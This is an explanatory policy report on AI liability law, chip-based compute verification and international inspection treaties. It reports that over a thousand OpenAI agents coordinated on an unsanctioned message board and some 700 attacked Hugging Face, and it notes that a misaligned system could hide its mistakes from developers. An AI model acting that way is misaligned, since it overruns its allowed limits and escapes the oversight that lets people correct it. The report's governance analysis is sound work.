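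The cap on liability weakens the incentive to prevent the worst accidents. An operator has the same financial reason to prevent a $20 billion accident as a $200 billion one, though the prospect of losing its plant gives it some reason to prevent both. Weil instead wants punitive damages to make developers pay most for risks of harm too large for them to compensate. A fund the size of the nuclear one would cover less than 0.2% of the losses in the earlier example of a $10 trillion catastrophe.

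Removing the cap would not solve the problem either. Japanese law put no limit on a nuclear operator's liability. After the 2011 Fukushima disaster, the government's estimate of compensation and clean-up costs passed ¥20 trillion, and the state had to provide the money to keep the operator in business.

Price–Anderson has always operated alongside a federal regulator that licenses reactors and sets safety rules, which fits van der Merwe and colleagues' view better than Weil's. The nuclear industry accepted compulsory insurance and a form of strict liability in return for a cap on damages, and AI developers might accept a similar bargain. Safety advocates would then have to decide whether a liability law with a cap was better than none.

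### Scenarios in which liability works

Liability makes developers more careful through experience. After an accident, the victims notice the harm, trace its cause, and sue, and companies and insurers then change what they do. This works best if harms are visible and survivable ones happen repeatedly before the worst one does.

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face partly fits this description. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a follow-up investigation by the AI evaluation group METR found that more than 1,200 OpenAI agents had coordinated on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 had carried out the attack. To win a negligence claim, Hugging Face would have to show that OpenAI had built its test environment carelessly, whereas strict liability would require it to show only that the agents had caused its losses. But ordinary compensation for one break-in would be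 a small expense for OpenAI. Weil's punitive damages would make more difference if a court accepted that the same behaviour could lead to a catastrophe.

The gradual scenario would probably include many incidents like this one. Courts could settle the main questions, insurers would collect records of losses, and developers would learn which precautions saved them money.

In a fast scenario with a warning, the first lawsuit might still be in its early stages when much more dangerous systems appeared. Insurers could act sooner than judges by raising premiums or refusing to renew cover, so compulsory insurance would be more useful there than strict liability alone. In a fast scenario without a warning, strict liability would affect developers only through their fear of future lawsuits. Turner and Kokotajlo expect that fear to have little influence in a race.

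A misaligned system could also hide its mistakes from its developer. Few accidents would then be visible, and insurers might lower premiums while the danger grew.

### How strict the proposed laws are

The main European and American proposals differ in whether they would apply without proof of carelessness:

| Measure | Strict? | Likely or declared opposition | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
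| EU AI Liability Directive | No | Technology companies and sceptical governments | Withdrawn in 2025 |
| AI LEAD Act | Partly | Industry and the White House | In a Senate committee |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | No | The White House and Republicans worried about China | No vote yet |
| CLAIM Act | Yes | Industry and the White House | Discussion draft in the House |

A liability law can be contested even if it isn't strict. The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, would still have required victims to show that a company was at fault. It would have helped them obtain evidence and, under certain conditions, let courts presume that the fault had led to the AI system's harmful output. Technology companies opposed it, and some governments thought the EU's revised product liability law was enough. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it foresaw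 no agreement.

The revised product law is stricter than the withdrawn directive. From 9 December 2026, it makes companies strictly liable when defective software, including AI, injures people or damages their property. But victims still have to show a defect, and in most member states a company can escape liability if scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed it. That exception could matter a great deal for AI systems whose behaviour surprises their developers.

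U.S. Senators Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced the *AI LEAD Act* in 2025. Bexis (2025), a blog by lawyers who defend companies in product-liability cases, identifies four routes to liability in the bill. Two of them, negligent design and failure to warn, require proof that the developer did not take reasonable care. The third covers broken promises about the product. The fourth would make a developer strictly liable for an "unreasonably dangerous" defect even if it had taken "all possible care".

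The strictness of the fourth route depends on what counts as a defect. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* explains that, under influential legal guidance from 1998, American judges should weigh risks against usefulness when they look for a design defect, an approach closer to negligence. If judges read the bill that way, the banks in the earlier example might again have to explain why the company should have run the containment test. The bill helps victims by counting a system's unexpected skills and behaviours as part of its "design" and by letting courts infer some defects from the kind of accident.

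The bill could also make the business or person who deployed the system liable in place of an insolvent developer. This would give a hospital choosing an AI supplier a reason to check the supplier's finances, but it could also ruin a small customer that had done nothing wrong. Developers could not use contracts to limit their liability unreasonably. The bill's definition of a developer covers anyone who designs or codes an AI system for their own or others' use, so the concern about small developers applies.

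According to a Senate Judiciary Committee summary, the bill would apply to any lawsuit filed after it becomes law, even if the harm happened earlier. The bill will expire in early January unless Congress passes it first, and Durbin is leaving the Senate.

Hawley and the Connecticut Democrat Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026 in response to a gap in the main federal hacking law. That law requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when an agent acts on its own (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). Weil warned that an agent could do something that would be a crime for a human while "no one could be liable under current law".

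The bill would make developers criminally and civilly liable for hacking by their agents if they failed to put reasonable safeguards in place and knew, or should have known, that the agents could hack (葉, 2026, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*). This is a negligence standard, so a company that took reasonable precautions would not be liable. Murphy said that executives could face prison. The fear of prison does not depend on a company's assets, so in this respect the bill could deter a nearly bankrupt company better than strict civil liability would.

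Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) covered a hearing the day before the announcement. The Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm urged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers, but most of Hawley's Republican colleagues on the panel spoke about staying ahead of China. If a negligence bill faces this resistance, a strict liability bill would probably face more.

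Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat who had worked with a Republican on a draft to preempt state AI laws, released a draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act on 7 October. Wu (2026) reported in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that the act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. According to Stanciuc, developers would be responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. The draft would therefore impose full strict liability, but Trahan has not yet introduced it as a bill.

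Most state laws also stop short of strict liability. A California law prevents defendants from blaming an AI system's autonomy for the harm it caused, but the law firm Jones Walker notes that it leaves their other defences in place. MultiState's *Who Pays When AI Causes Harm?* describes some state proposals that would instead limit liability through safe harbours for companies that follow recognised risk-management practices. In the containment example, a safe harbour would protect the company if the test was not on the official list.

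Advocates of strict liability can find some support in the White House's position. According to Stanciuc, Bessent told Congress that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". Read literally, that is strict liability. But Bessent and Sacks cite liability under existing law as a reason not to write new rules, so their support for the principle does not imply support for Trahan's draft.

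An advocate could instead seek strict liability for a narrow group of harms, such as break-ins by AI agents. Hawley and Trahan have both proposed laws on harm caused by AI agents, and Hawley has accepted strict liability for some defective AI products. Such a law would give courts and insurers experience with the kind of accident AI agents are already causing, though it would not stop a reckless race.

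## Engineering studies of verification built into AI chips

Pause laws, insurance premiums and treaties all depend on facts that a developer or government may want to hide, such as how many chips it has and what they are computing. Inspections of data centres reveal only some of these facts. A nuclear inspector can measure uranium enrichment, but as *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) points out, permitted and prohibited computations leave no physical traces that an inspector could use to tell them apart. Engineers have therefore proposed building verification into the chips.

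### Locating a chip by signal delay

An advanced AI chip holds a secret cryptographic key with which it signs messages, and nobody without the key can forge the signature. To check where the chip is, a "landmark" server at a known place sends it a random number. The chip signs the number and returns it, and the server checks the signature and times the reply. The signal covers the distance twice and cannot travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so:

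*Maximum distance in km = 300 × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2*

Suppose a company in southern Malaysia has registered a chip, and the chip replies to a landmark in Singapore in 4 milliseconds. The chip is then at most 600 km away. The Chinese island of Hainan is nearly 2,000 km from Singapore, and a reply from there would take at least 13 milliseconds, so the chip is not in China.

Light travels about a third slower in optical fibre, which would lower the limit to 400 km, but officials should be careful with this lower figure. Avellar and Grunewald (2026) warn in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that smugglers could use fast private lines to make a chip seem closer than it is. This could fool an official who assumed ordinary network speeds, although no line can carry a signal faster than light.

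A slow reply is much weaker evidence of where a chip is. A chip that takes 30 milliseconds to reply could be 4,500 km away, far enough to be in Shanghai, or it could be nearby on a congested network. Its owner can also add delay on purpose. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) calls round-trip time one-sided evidence because it can show that a chip is near a landmark but not that it is far away. Regulators would therefore have to treat the lack of a fast reply as a reason to investigate. In the paper's tests, 167 landmarks placed one older Nvidia chip within 270 km of its declared site and rejected all 11 false locations. For a newer chip, the figure was 44 km. That is precise enough to tell whether a chip is in Malaysia or China, but not which of two neighbouring companies' data centres it is in.

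Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the chip software would cost under $1 million and the landmarks $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, which is small compared with a large chipmaker's profits. The check works only after someone installs and connects the chip, so it cannot detect a theft in transit until the chip fails to come online where it should.

The main security risk is that somebody extracts a chip's key, which would let an accomplice in Singapore sign replies on behalf of a chip in Shenzhen. Copying a key is still much harder than copying a label, and a dummy server without the key could not sign a reply. In 2026, American prosecutors accused three men linked to the server maker Super Micro of showing inspectors dummy servers with fake serial-number stickers after the real ones had gone to China.

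### Workload reports, cluster limits, licences and seals

A chip can also sign statements about itself. Nvidia's H100 can already prove that it is genuine and runs approved firmware (its built-in software). It also counts its own operations, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that these counters were designed for debugging and can be manipulated through the firmware.

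A trustworthy workload report would show that a training run stayed under a limit, or used only approved data, without revealing the model. Under one proposal, chips would save cryptographic fingerprints of the model at intervals during training. Inspectors would pick a stretch of the run, repeat it on a cluster that both sides trust, and check whether the fingerprints match. This could confirm the declared run, but it would not detect a second run on chips that the developer never disclosed.

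Frontier training normally needs thousands of chips exchanging data at high speed, so some proposals limit how chips can be linked into clusters. In the "fixed set" design by Gabriel Kulp and other RAND researchers, a chip communicates at full speed only with a group of chips that the regulator has authorised in advance. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, suggest encrypting the links between chips. This could show which chips are working together and cap their number.

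With a time-limited licence, a chip works normally only while it holds current authorisation from a regulator. It checks the licence itself, so it doesn't need to stay online. In RAND's version, the chip's performance falls to 1 percent of normal when the licence expires. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) describes a version that could reach some existing chips within a year through a firmware update.

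*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a more secure design for future chips, in which thousands of small circuits each block an essential function when authorisation runs out. At 40,000 transistors each, 10,000 of these circuits would use 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion. Ansari thinks 40,000 transistors per circuit looks tight once designers add protection against electrical attacks.

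Licences could ration computing directly. If a regulator licensed each chip for 10²¹ operations, roughly a month of training on an H100, ten thousand chips could together perform 10²⁵ operations, the level above which the EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk. But a company that quietly gathered 100,000 licensed chips could perform ten times as many operations. The regulator would therefore also need to know who held the chips, or to limit how many could work together.

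Because anyone who owns a chip can open it, the most ambitious designs add a physical seal. In a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, a sealed box contains the AI chip and a second processor that monitors every instruction and data transfer. If somebody breaks into the box, the device wipes its keys and can permanently disable the chip. The guarantee is called "flexible" because governments could agree on new rules and load them later. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) covers both new chips and retrofits. Ansari notes that nobody has published an estimate of how much the second processor would slow the AI chip.

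The seal does not have to be unbreakable. A state laboratory could probably break one, but Ansari considers it implausible that even a state would open thousands of chips one by one, and inspectors might find the damage. The greater danger from a state is a hidden flaw planted at the factory, which would affect every chip in a production run.

| Mechanism | What it can establish | Stage in 2026 |
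|---|---|---|
| Signed identity | The chip is genuine and runs approved firmware | Built into chips on sale |
| Signal delay | The chip is within a certain distance of a landmark | Prototyped on the H100; Nvidia is developing its own version |
| Signed workload report | How much computing a run used, and on what data | Some components exist |
| Cluster limit | How many chips can train together at full speed | Design only |
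| Time-limited licence | The chip has not exceeded its authorised use | Design only, though Intel sells paid features in a similar way |
| Sealed enclosure | Nobody has interfered with the chip or its reports | Design only |

The H100 prototype is more developed than Barnett and colleagues' low 2025 rating suggested, but that rating still fits a version that could withstand attacks by a state that physically possesses the chip.

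The designs at the bottom of the table will take years. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop on-chip metering, and another four years before enough chips have it. On that estimate, a programme that began in January 2027 would finish between mid-2032 and early 2035. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives an estimate of two to three years for a device attached beside the chip, including production and retrofitting. If AI development is fast, governments will mostly have to rely on features chips already have.

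### Scenarios in which chip verification helps

Export enforcement needs the least new technology. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, found that restricted Nvidia chips still reach China through university purchases and shipments via Southeast Asia. The Commerce Department's export bureau has too few staff to visit every buyer. In a June 2025 report, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) recommended that chip designers add software location checks so that owners could prove their chips were not in China.

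*Tracking AI Chips*, a study from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, judges that location checks would give investigators leads and raise smugglers' costs, at a feasible but "non-trivial" price. It also warns that policymakers have paid too little attention to the method's shortcomings. One gap is remote access, since location checks would not flag a Chinese company that rented time on chips in Malaysia.

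Enforcing a domestic limit on training requires evidence about workloads, but the government has legal authority over the companies involved. Cloud providers already record how many chips each customer uses and for how long. Classifiers trained on power and network data have recognised AI training with 95 percent accuracy, though nobody has systematically tested them against customers trying to disguise it. Ansari thinks the H100's existing counters could be enough for near-term rules if providers cooperate, though a developer racing for superintelligence might not.

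Treaty verification is the most demanding use of the chips, because each government would suspect the other of cheating, hold its own chips, and have laboratories capable of attacking them. O'Gara and colleagues hope that reliable reports would reduce the fear of falling behind a rival who cheats. But the mechanisms that matter most to a treaty, such as metering and proof of training, are among the least mature in Ansari's comparison. Avellar and Grunewald see export enforcement as a chance to test verification before it is needed for a treaty. This is a good argument for location checks but a weaker one for everything else, because export officials have little use for a record of how a model was trained.

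### Where chip verification fails

The most immediate gap in verification is chips that have already been sold. A firmware update could add location checks to many of them, but smugglers have no reason to install it, and nobody can retrofit a chip without first finding it. The gap will shrink as newer chips replace old ones, but that could take most of a decade, and a fast scenario could be over in two or three years.

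Foreign production could make the gap permanent. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, find that the American decision to sell H200 chips to China does not appear to be changing China's drive to make its own. CSET reports that Chinese makers of chip-production tools keep gaining market share, although lithography, the step that prints circuits onto silicon, is still one of their weakest areas. If a verification mechanism takes until 2035 to spread, American designers may no longer dominate the market by then.

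Cheaper training methods would weaken some mechanisms much more than others. A developer can train a large model, never release it, and use its outputs to train a smaller one that stays under a legal limit. Start-ups have also trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections, and one project synchronised its machines only every 38 minutes. Those models are small by frontier standards, but a limit on the speed of links between chips would barely have affected their training. A location check would still have worked, because it doesn't depend on how the chips cooperate.

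The more powerful the mechanism, the greater the risk that a government will misuse it. A location check shows an official where a chip is, whereas a licensing system would let whoever issues the licences shut down data centres in another country, perhaps during a trade dispute. Ansari expects many importing states to find that unacceptable. A chip could require approval from several governments, but nobody has settled what should happen when one of them refuses or fails to answer. Privacy is easier to protect. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) suggests that a chip could measure its own distance from the landmarks and report only that it is in a permitted area.

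### The dispute over security and sales

In 2025, Chinese authorities questioned the security of Nvidia's chips. Nvidia replied that the chips had no "kill switches" or back doors and that both were bad ideas, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. A location check requires neither, because it reads no customer data and cannot turn anything off. But Transformer suggests that it poses the same commercial risk to Nvidia, since foreign customers who distrust American chips can buy from a Chinese rival such as Huawei.

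O'Gara and colleagues expect verification to help sales in some countries. If American officials could see that chips sold to a third country had stayed there, they would have less reason to extend export controls to that country. Verification could plausibly help sales to some customers and hurt sales to others. A buyer in Malaysia might accept tracking in exchange for access, while a Chinese buyer who can already get a domestic chip might not.

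Nvidia's complaint about kill switches does apply to licences, and its fear that mandatory location checks will lead to mandatory licences is reasonable. Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, co-sponsors the Chip Security Act, the main bill on location checks, and plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require licences to operate advanced chips. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the act, says that companies would keep the location data and alert the government only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. But the text that a House committee approved in March 2026 would require a report whenever a check failed to confirm that a chip had not been diverted, and it would let the Commerce Department record the location and user of every exported chip.

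The industry also disputes that the technology works. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the act's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Foster told MIT Technology Review in November that Nvidia's representatives had said privately, "yeah, of course we can do this". The representatives put nothing in writing, Nvidia did not respond to the magazine, and Foster wants the bill to pass, so his account is weak evidence by itself.

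Nvidia's own product is stronger evidence. In December 2025 it announced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres. A year later it said it would require specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States to use it, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Chips can therefore be tracked when the customer cooperates. The association has a better case when it calls the act's requirements untested, because nobody has tried them at scale against smugglers who know how the check works.

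### The Chip Security Act and the 2026 defence bill

Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and members of both parties sponsored a House version. That July, the White House's AI Action Plan also called for exploring location checks. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the act unanimously in March 2026, but by then its timetable had become much slower.

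*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post by a self-described non-lawyer, compares the act's earlier and current texts. Commerce originally had 180 days to require security mechanisms on exported chips and now has a year. It could choose periodic audits instead of anything built into the chip. An assessment of stronger mechanisms was due after one year and is now due after two. Commerce then "may" require those mechanisms within two more years, where the earlier text used "shall". Stronger mechanisms could therefore be required as late as four years after the act passes, if they are required at all.

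A contested bill is often more likely to pass as part of a larger one. Congress has passed the National Defense Authorization Act every year for more than half a century. Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, reported for the South China Morning Post in July that the Senate version was set to absorb the Chip Security Act, the AI Overwatch Act and the MATCH Act. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales to China of chips in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell for at least 18 months. The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking equipment.

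On 3 December, Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the chip measures, according to a Politico report cited in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal wrote the next day that Scott's approval was the last one needed and that House and Senate leaders had agreed to include all three bills. But Congress had not yet released the final text, so the Chip Security Act's inclusion was not certain. Marketplace's *Could Nvidia's scandals lead Congress to rein in chip sales?* (2026) quoted an advocate who put the chance that at least a couple of the measures would pass at up to 65 percent.

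In 2025 the White House backed Nvidia's successful effort to remove a similar measure, the GAIN AI Act, from that year's defence bill. In November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that older Nvidia chips needed no further restrictions (ABC News, *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports*, 2026). But Darrell West of the Brookings Institution told Marketplace that Trump would have to sign almost anything in the defence bill because he wants the military spending. Marketplace also attributes the bills' new momentum to the scandal in which Jensen Huang briefly lost his job as Nvidia's chief executive in November. Their sponsors could act at once because the bills were already drafted and one had cleared a committee.

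### What the China hawks' support buys

China hawks would want location checks even if every AI system were safe. American chips in China can train military systems and help Chinese developers catch up, and smugglers get around the export controls meant to prevent this. Location checks also have support beyond the hawks. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat who backs all three bills, told the December hearing that "any chip that leaves the United States should be tagged".

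This support could give advocates of verification a network of landmark servers, officials who know how to investigate a failed check, and a growing stock of chips whose rough location can be checked. All of these would be useful under a treaty or during a pause.

It would not provide evidence about what the chips are computing, or about chips that never leave the United States. The hawks' support could also fade if the policy behind it changes. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment told Transformer that location checks make sense only while Washington wants to restrict China's access to chips, and the H200 sales show how quickly that can change.

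The act might make a treaty harder to reach. The Chinese embassy has condemned the three bills as likely to damage supply chains. If Beijing first encounters chip verification as an American tool for policing Chinese buyers, it may distrust the same technology when a negotiator proposes sharing it. FlexHEG's designers recommend open-source components that anyone can examine, which would help, but Beijing would still have to trust the factory that makes them.

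The hawks would probably pursue location checks anyway, so a safety group adds little by lobbying for the act to pass. It could have more influence on provisions that the hawks care less about. Rehman proposes making Commerce's optional record of exported chips compulsory, because treaty inspectors would later need it. A group could also ask Commerce to include workload reports when it assesses stronger mechanisms. Either request would use less political capital than a separate bill, though workload reports would give chipmakers a new reason to resist.

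## Treaty designs and arms-control history on international inspection

A location check can show an American official that an exported chip is still in Malaysia, but the Chinese government would want to know what American companies are doing in Texas, and it has little reason to trust records that Americans keep. An agreement to limit AI development would probably have to let each country's inspectors into the other's data centres. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted similar inspections for nuclear missiles in 1987, after four decades in which the Soviet government had mostly refused to admit foreign inspectors.

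### How inspectors would check an agreement

Each government would first declare its large data centres, the AI chips in them and the output of its chip factories. Inspectors would visit the sites, count the chips and compare the totals with manufacturers' sales records.

The checks are only as reliable as the initial list of chips. CNAS estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of about 140,000. Working together, 140,000 chips like the H100 would take about five hours to perform 10²⁴ operations, the limit in one of the treaty designs below.

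Smuggling could also ruin a deal that both governments wanted. In *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview by the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project points out that Beijing may not know where its smuggled chips are, so it could be unable to prove that it had no secret project even if it was telling the truth. Kokotajlo would either enforce the American export controls properly or repeal them.

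Governments can check some declarations from outside a site. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compared images of two sites, one in the United Arab Emirates and one in Memphis, with their owners' announcements and found that the announcements did not always match the activity there. Satellites can reveal an undeclared building, but they can't show whether the chips inside are training a new model or answering customers' questions.

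Inspectors can learn that only by checking the workload. The crudest method is to switch everything off, which Kokotajlo says officials could verify today by going to each data centre and feeling whether the chips are cold. Both treaty designs rely instead on monitoring equipment that would let data centres keep running finished models.

Challenge inspections let a government demand access at short notice to an undeclared site it suspects. The suspicion might come from an intelligence agency, unusual electricity use or a whistleblower. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives its members this right, but none used it in the convention's first 25 years, probably in part because a mistaken accusation is embarrassing and invites an accusation in return.

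A cheating government would have to get past all of these checks. It would need chips missing from the sales records, a building and power supply that attracted no attention, and hundreds of skilled employees who kept quiet.

### MIRI's draft agreement

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's treaty design, in which the United States and China would lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. The authors estimate that an American pause alone would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up. If only the United States and China paused, somebody else would probably catch up in a couple of years.

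The agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. The ban would start well below the scale of frontier training runs. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous.

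Nobody could keep more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At 10²¹ operations per chip each month, they would pass the 10²² approval threshold in under three weeks but would need just over five years to reach the ban at 10²⁴. Someone with a small cluster could therefore evade the approval rule but would struggle to break the ban.

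Those numbers hold only if training methods stop improving. The computing needed to reach a given level of ability has historically fallen about threefold each year. At that rate, a developer could match DeepSeek-R1 within the 10²⁴ limit after about 15 months. To keep the same protection, inspectors would have to lower the 16-chip limit to about five chips after one year and to less than one after three. A single invention can also match several ordinary improvements. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed about sevenfold.

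Scher and colleagues want to ban research that advances general AI or helps people evade monitoring, while allowing narrow uses such as self-driving cars. They think enforcement is possible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Governments would interview researchers, protect whistleblowers and gather intelligence. Inspectors would also check that permitted training runs used only approved methods, since an unfamiliar method would suggest that somebody had done forbidden research.

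Restrictions on algorithm research are the hardest part of the agreement to verify, because a researcher can work out an algorithm on paper, whereas a data centre needs a power station. They would also draw opposition from universities and individual scientists, most of whom have no stake in a limit on giant training runs.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the agreement would also give up some useful technology and the American lead, hurt industry and financial markets, create openings for authoritarian abuse, and risk leaking secrets through inspections. They answer the concern about authoritarianism by arguing that the present course could leave between one and ten people in control of superintelligence. They also accept that neither government was worried enough in 2025 to sign, and propose starting with transparency and confidence-building measures.

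### AI 2040: Plan A

The AI Futures Project published its alternative in July 2026. Axios' *First look* (2026) summarised the plan as slowing everything down, though AI would still transform the economy. The United States and China would forbid the rapid self-improvement that automated AI research might make possible, and superintelligence would arrive in about 2040 instead of 2030.

Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, explains the inspection system in *Introducing Plan A*. The two countries would first take joint control of the supply of new chips, then locate existing ones, then move nearly all of them to sites that both could audit. Auditors at the chip factories could follow new chips to their destinations. The team estimates that the governments could find 98.5 percent of existing chips.

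The plan tolerates some cheating. In the comments on thezvi's post, someone writing as a member of the team said a covert project would have about a thirtieth of the computing power that the leading laboratories had before the deal. In the team's model, such a project has around a 10 percent chance of reaching the level of top human experts undetected before 2040. Kokotajlo adds that anyone who thinks a small hidden cluster could quickly produce superintelligence should be even more worried about today's giant ones.

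Kokotajlo wants companies to publish almost everything about their research, including live logs from training sites, but not the finished models. If auditors came only once a month, a company could do something dangerous between visits. An official might also mistake a dangerous experiment for harmless safety research, whereas a rival company would know enough to recognise it and have a motive to complain. Some of Kokotajlo's co-authors thought ordinary audits would probably be enough.

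Under the plan, each country would supervise its own companies instead of relying on a global regulator. It would watch what the others allowed and use diplomatic pressure when it disagreed. As a last resort, either power could destroy the other's new computing capacity. New chips might need time-limited licences from the rival country. Alternatively, the United States could build its new data centres in Mongolia and China could build its own in Canada, so that seizing them would not mean attacking either homeland. These measures are meant to remove the chips that would otherwise pile up during the slowdown. Kokotajlo fears that with those chips, developers could do in a month what would have taken a year before the deal.

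| | MIRI's draft agreement | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| **Aim** | Halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades | Delay superintelligence until about 2040 |
| **Main limit** | No training above 10²⁴ operations | A ceiling on capabilities that both countries raise together |
| **AI research** | Ban the dangerous kinds | Publish nearly all of it |
| **Chips** | Monitor any group larger than 16 H100s | Move nearly all to sites that both countries can audit |
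| **Response to serious cheating** | Sanctions, then disruption of the project | Diplomatic pressure, then destruction of new data centres |

The equipment looks cheap for the industry. Kokotajlo puts the initial hardware at less than $10 billion and later equipment at 0.1 to 1 percent of the cost of each new data centre, or $10 million to $100 million on a $10 billion site. A crash programme to get it working would take 6 to 18 months. The political difficulty is much greater, because companies would lose their research secrets and have to stop new training while engineers installed the equipment.

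The authors do not expect governments to adopt the plan. 80,000 Hours puts the chance of Plan A "or something like it" at 5 to 20 percent, a little above the authors' individual estimates of 3 to 15 percent. Lawfare notes that Kokotajlo changed his estimate after publication. The authors are also unsure that an agreement would last. Friedman writes in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that their analysis gives it about a 48 percent chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. Combined with the 3 to 15 percent range, this implies about a 2 to 8 percent chance that a deal happens and stays healthy for a decade.

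An agreement that failed after six years could still be worthwhile if researchers used the time well. Kokotajlo thinks a collapse would leave the world no worse off than having no deal. That outcome depends heavily on governments destroying the extra chips, which they might refuse to do once their economies relied on the chips.

### Why a workable design may still have no buyers

Friedman's main objection is that Plan A treats a shared danger as if it were a bargain both sides would accept. The plan attracts China by offering access to American algorithms and time to catch up, but Washington would find those concessions the hardest to make. If the deal instead preserved a large American lead, Beijing would see it as containment. Better monitoring can't solve this, because it lets each government check whether the other is complying, but not whether the terms are worth keeping.

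Friedman also thinks the plan relies on each country gaining the other's strengths, with the American government directing private companies as China's can and China becoming as open to independent auditors as the United States. But Congress, the courts and the states could all slow an American president, and the Chinese Communist Party may prefer weaker AI under its own control to stronger AI under foreign inspection. Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands would bargain too, since they control parts of the chip supply chain.

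Another critique, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, objects that the plan has no procedure for deciding what to forbid, although it explains in detail how governments would detect dangerous research and could destroy each other's chips. In one episode, a Chinese company finds a way for AI systems to keep learning on the job. American officials want it stopped, Chinese officials do not, and the two presidents bargain and shout at each other until they agree. Few governments would put their economies at a rival's mercy without knowing how they would settle such disputes.

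Friedman also doubts that the threat of destroying chips would work like nuclear deterrence. Radar can detect a missile launch, and each side knows that the other can see it. The signal for destroying data centres would be a judgement by experts, who often disagree, that someone's AI research had become too dangerous. Friedman adds that a frightened government could be tempted to strike first because data centres are easy to destroy.

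Kokotajlo responds to doubts about feasibility by saying that Plan A is a recommendation, not a forecast. The authors told Axios that it is "still good to recommend what would actually be good", even to an audience that probably won't listen. Kokotajlo also argues that political limits can change very quickly. The Trump administration went from opposing AI regulation to using export controls against Anthropic's models, and the United States allied with the Soviet Union after Hitler invaded it.

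The examples show that governments can reverse themselves in a crisis, but the export order required nobody else's consent and lasted less than three weeks. The wartime allies had a common enemy that was already attacking one of them. With AI, both governments would have to become frightened at about the same time and blame the technology instead of each other.

The team replied to the criticism about the missing procedure by saying that they had debated how much structure to include and would welcome a better proposal. They think transparency would improve on the status quo even if countries settled disputes case by case. That is a fair defence of the plan as an improvement, but a weaker defence of its chances of being adopted, because the critic argues that governments would refuse to sign without a procedure.

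The scenario starts with a deal with China, but Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. Beijing would take the offer more seriously if Washington had already accepted some restrictions. One possible rule would limit AI companies to using 20 percent of their computing power for research and training, compared with perhaps half today. Kokotajlo guesses that this would slow American progress by 25 to 50 percent, and Chinese progress by nearly as much, because Chinese developers copy many American advances.

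If this is right, advocates can do useful work before they persuade Beijing, but they still need to persuade Washington, where the standard argument against domestic rules is that the US could lose to China.

### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946, Bernard Baruch presented an American plan for nuclear energy to the United Nations. An international authority would own or manage every dangerous nuclear activity, starting with uranium mines, and would inspect all others. No country could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment for violations. The United States, the only country with atomic bombs, would give them up after the controls were working.

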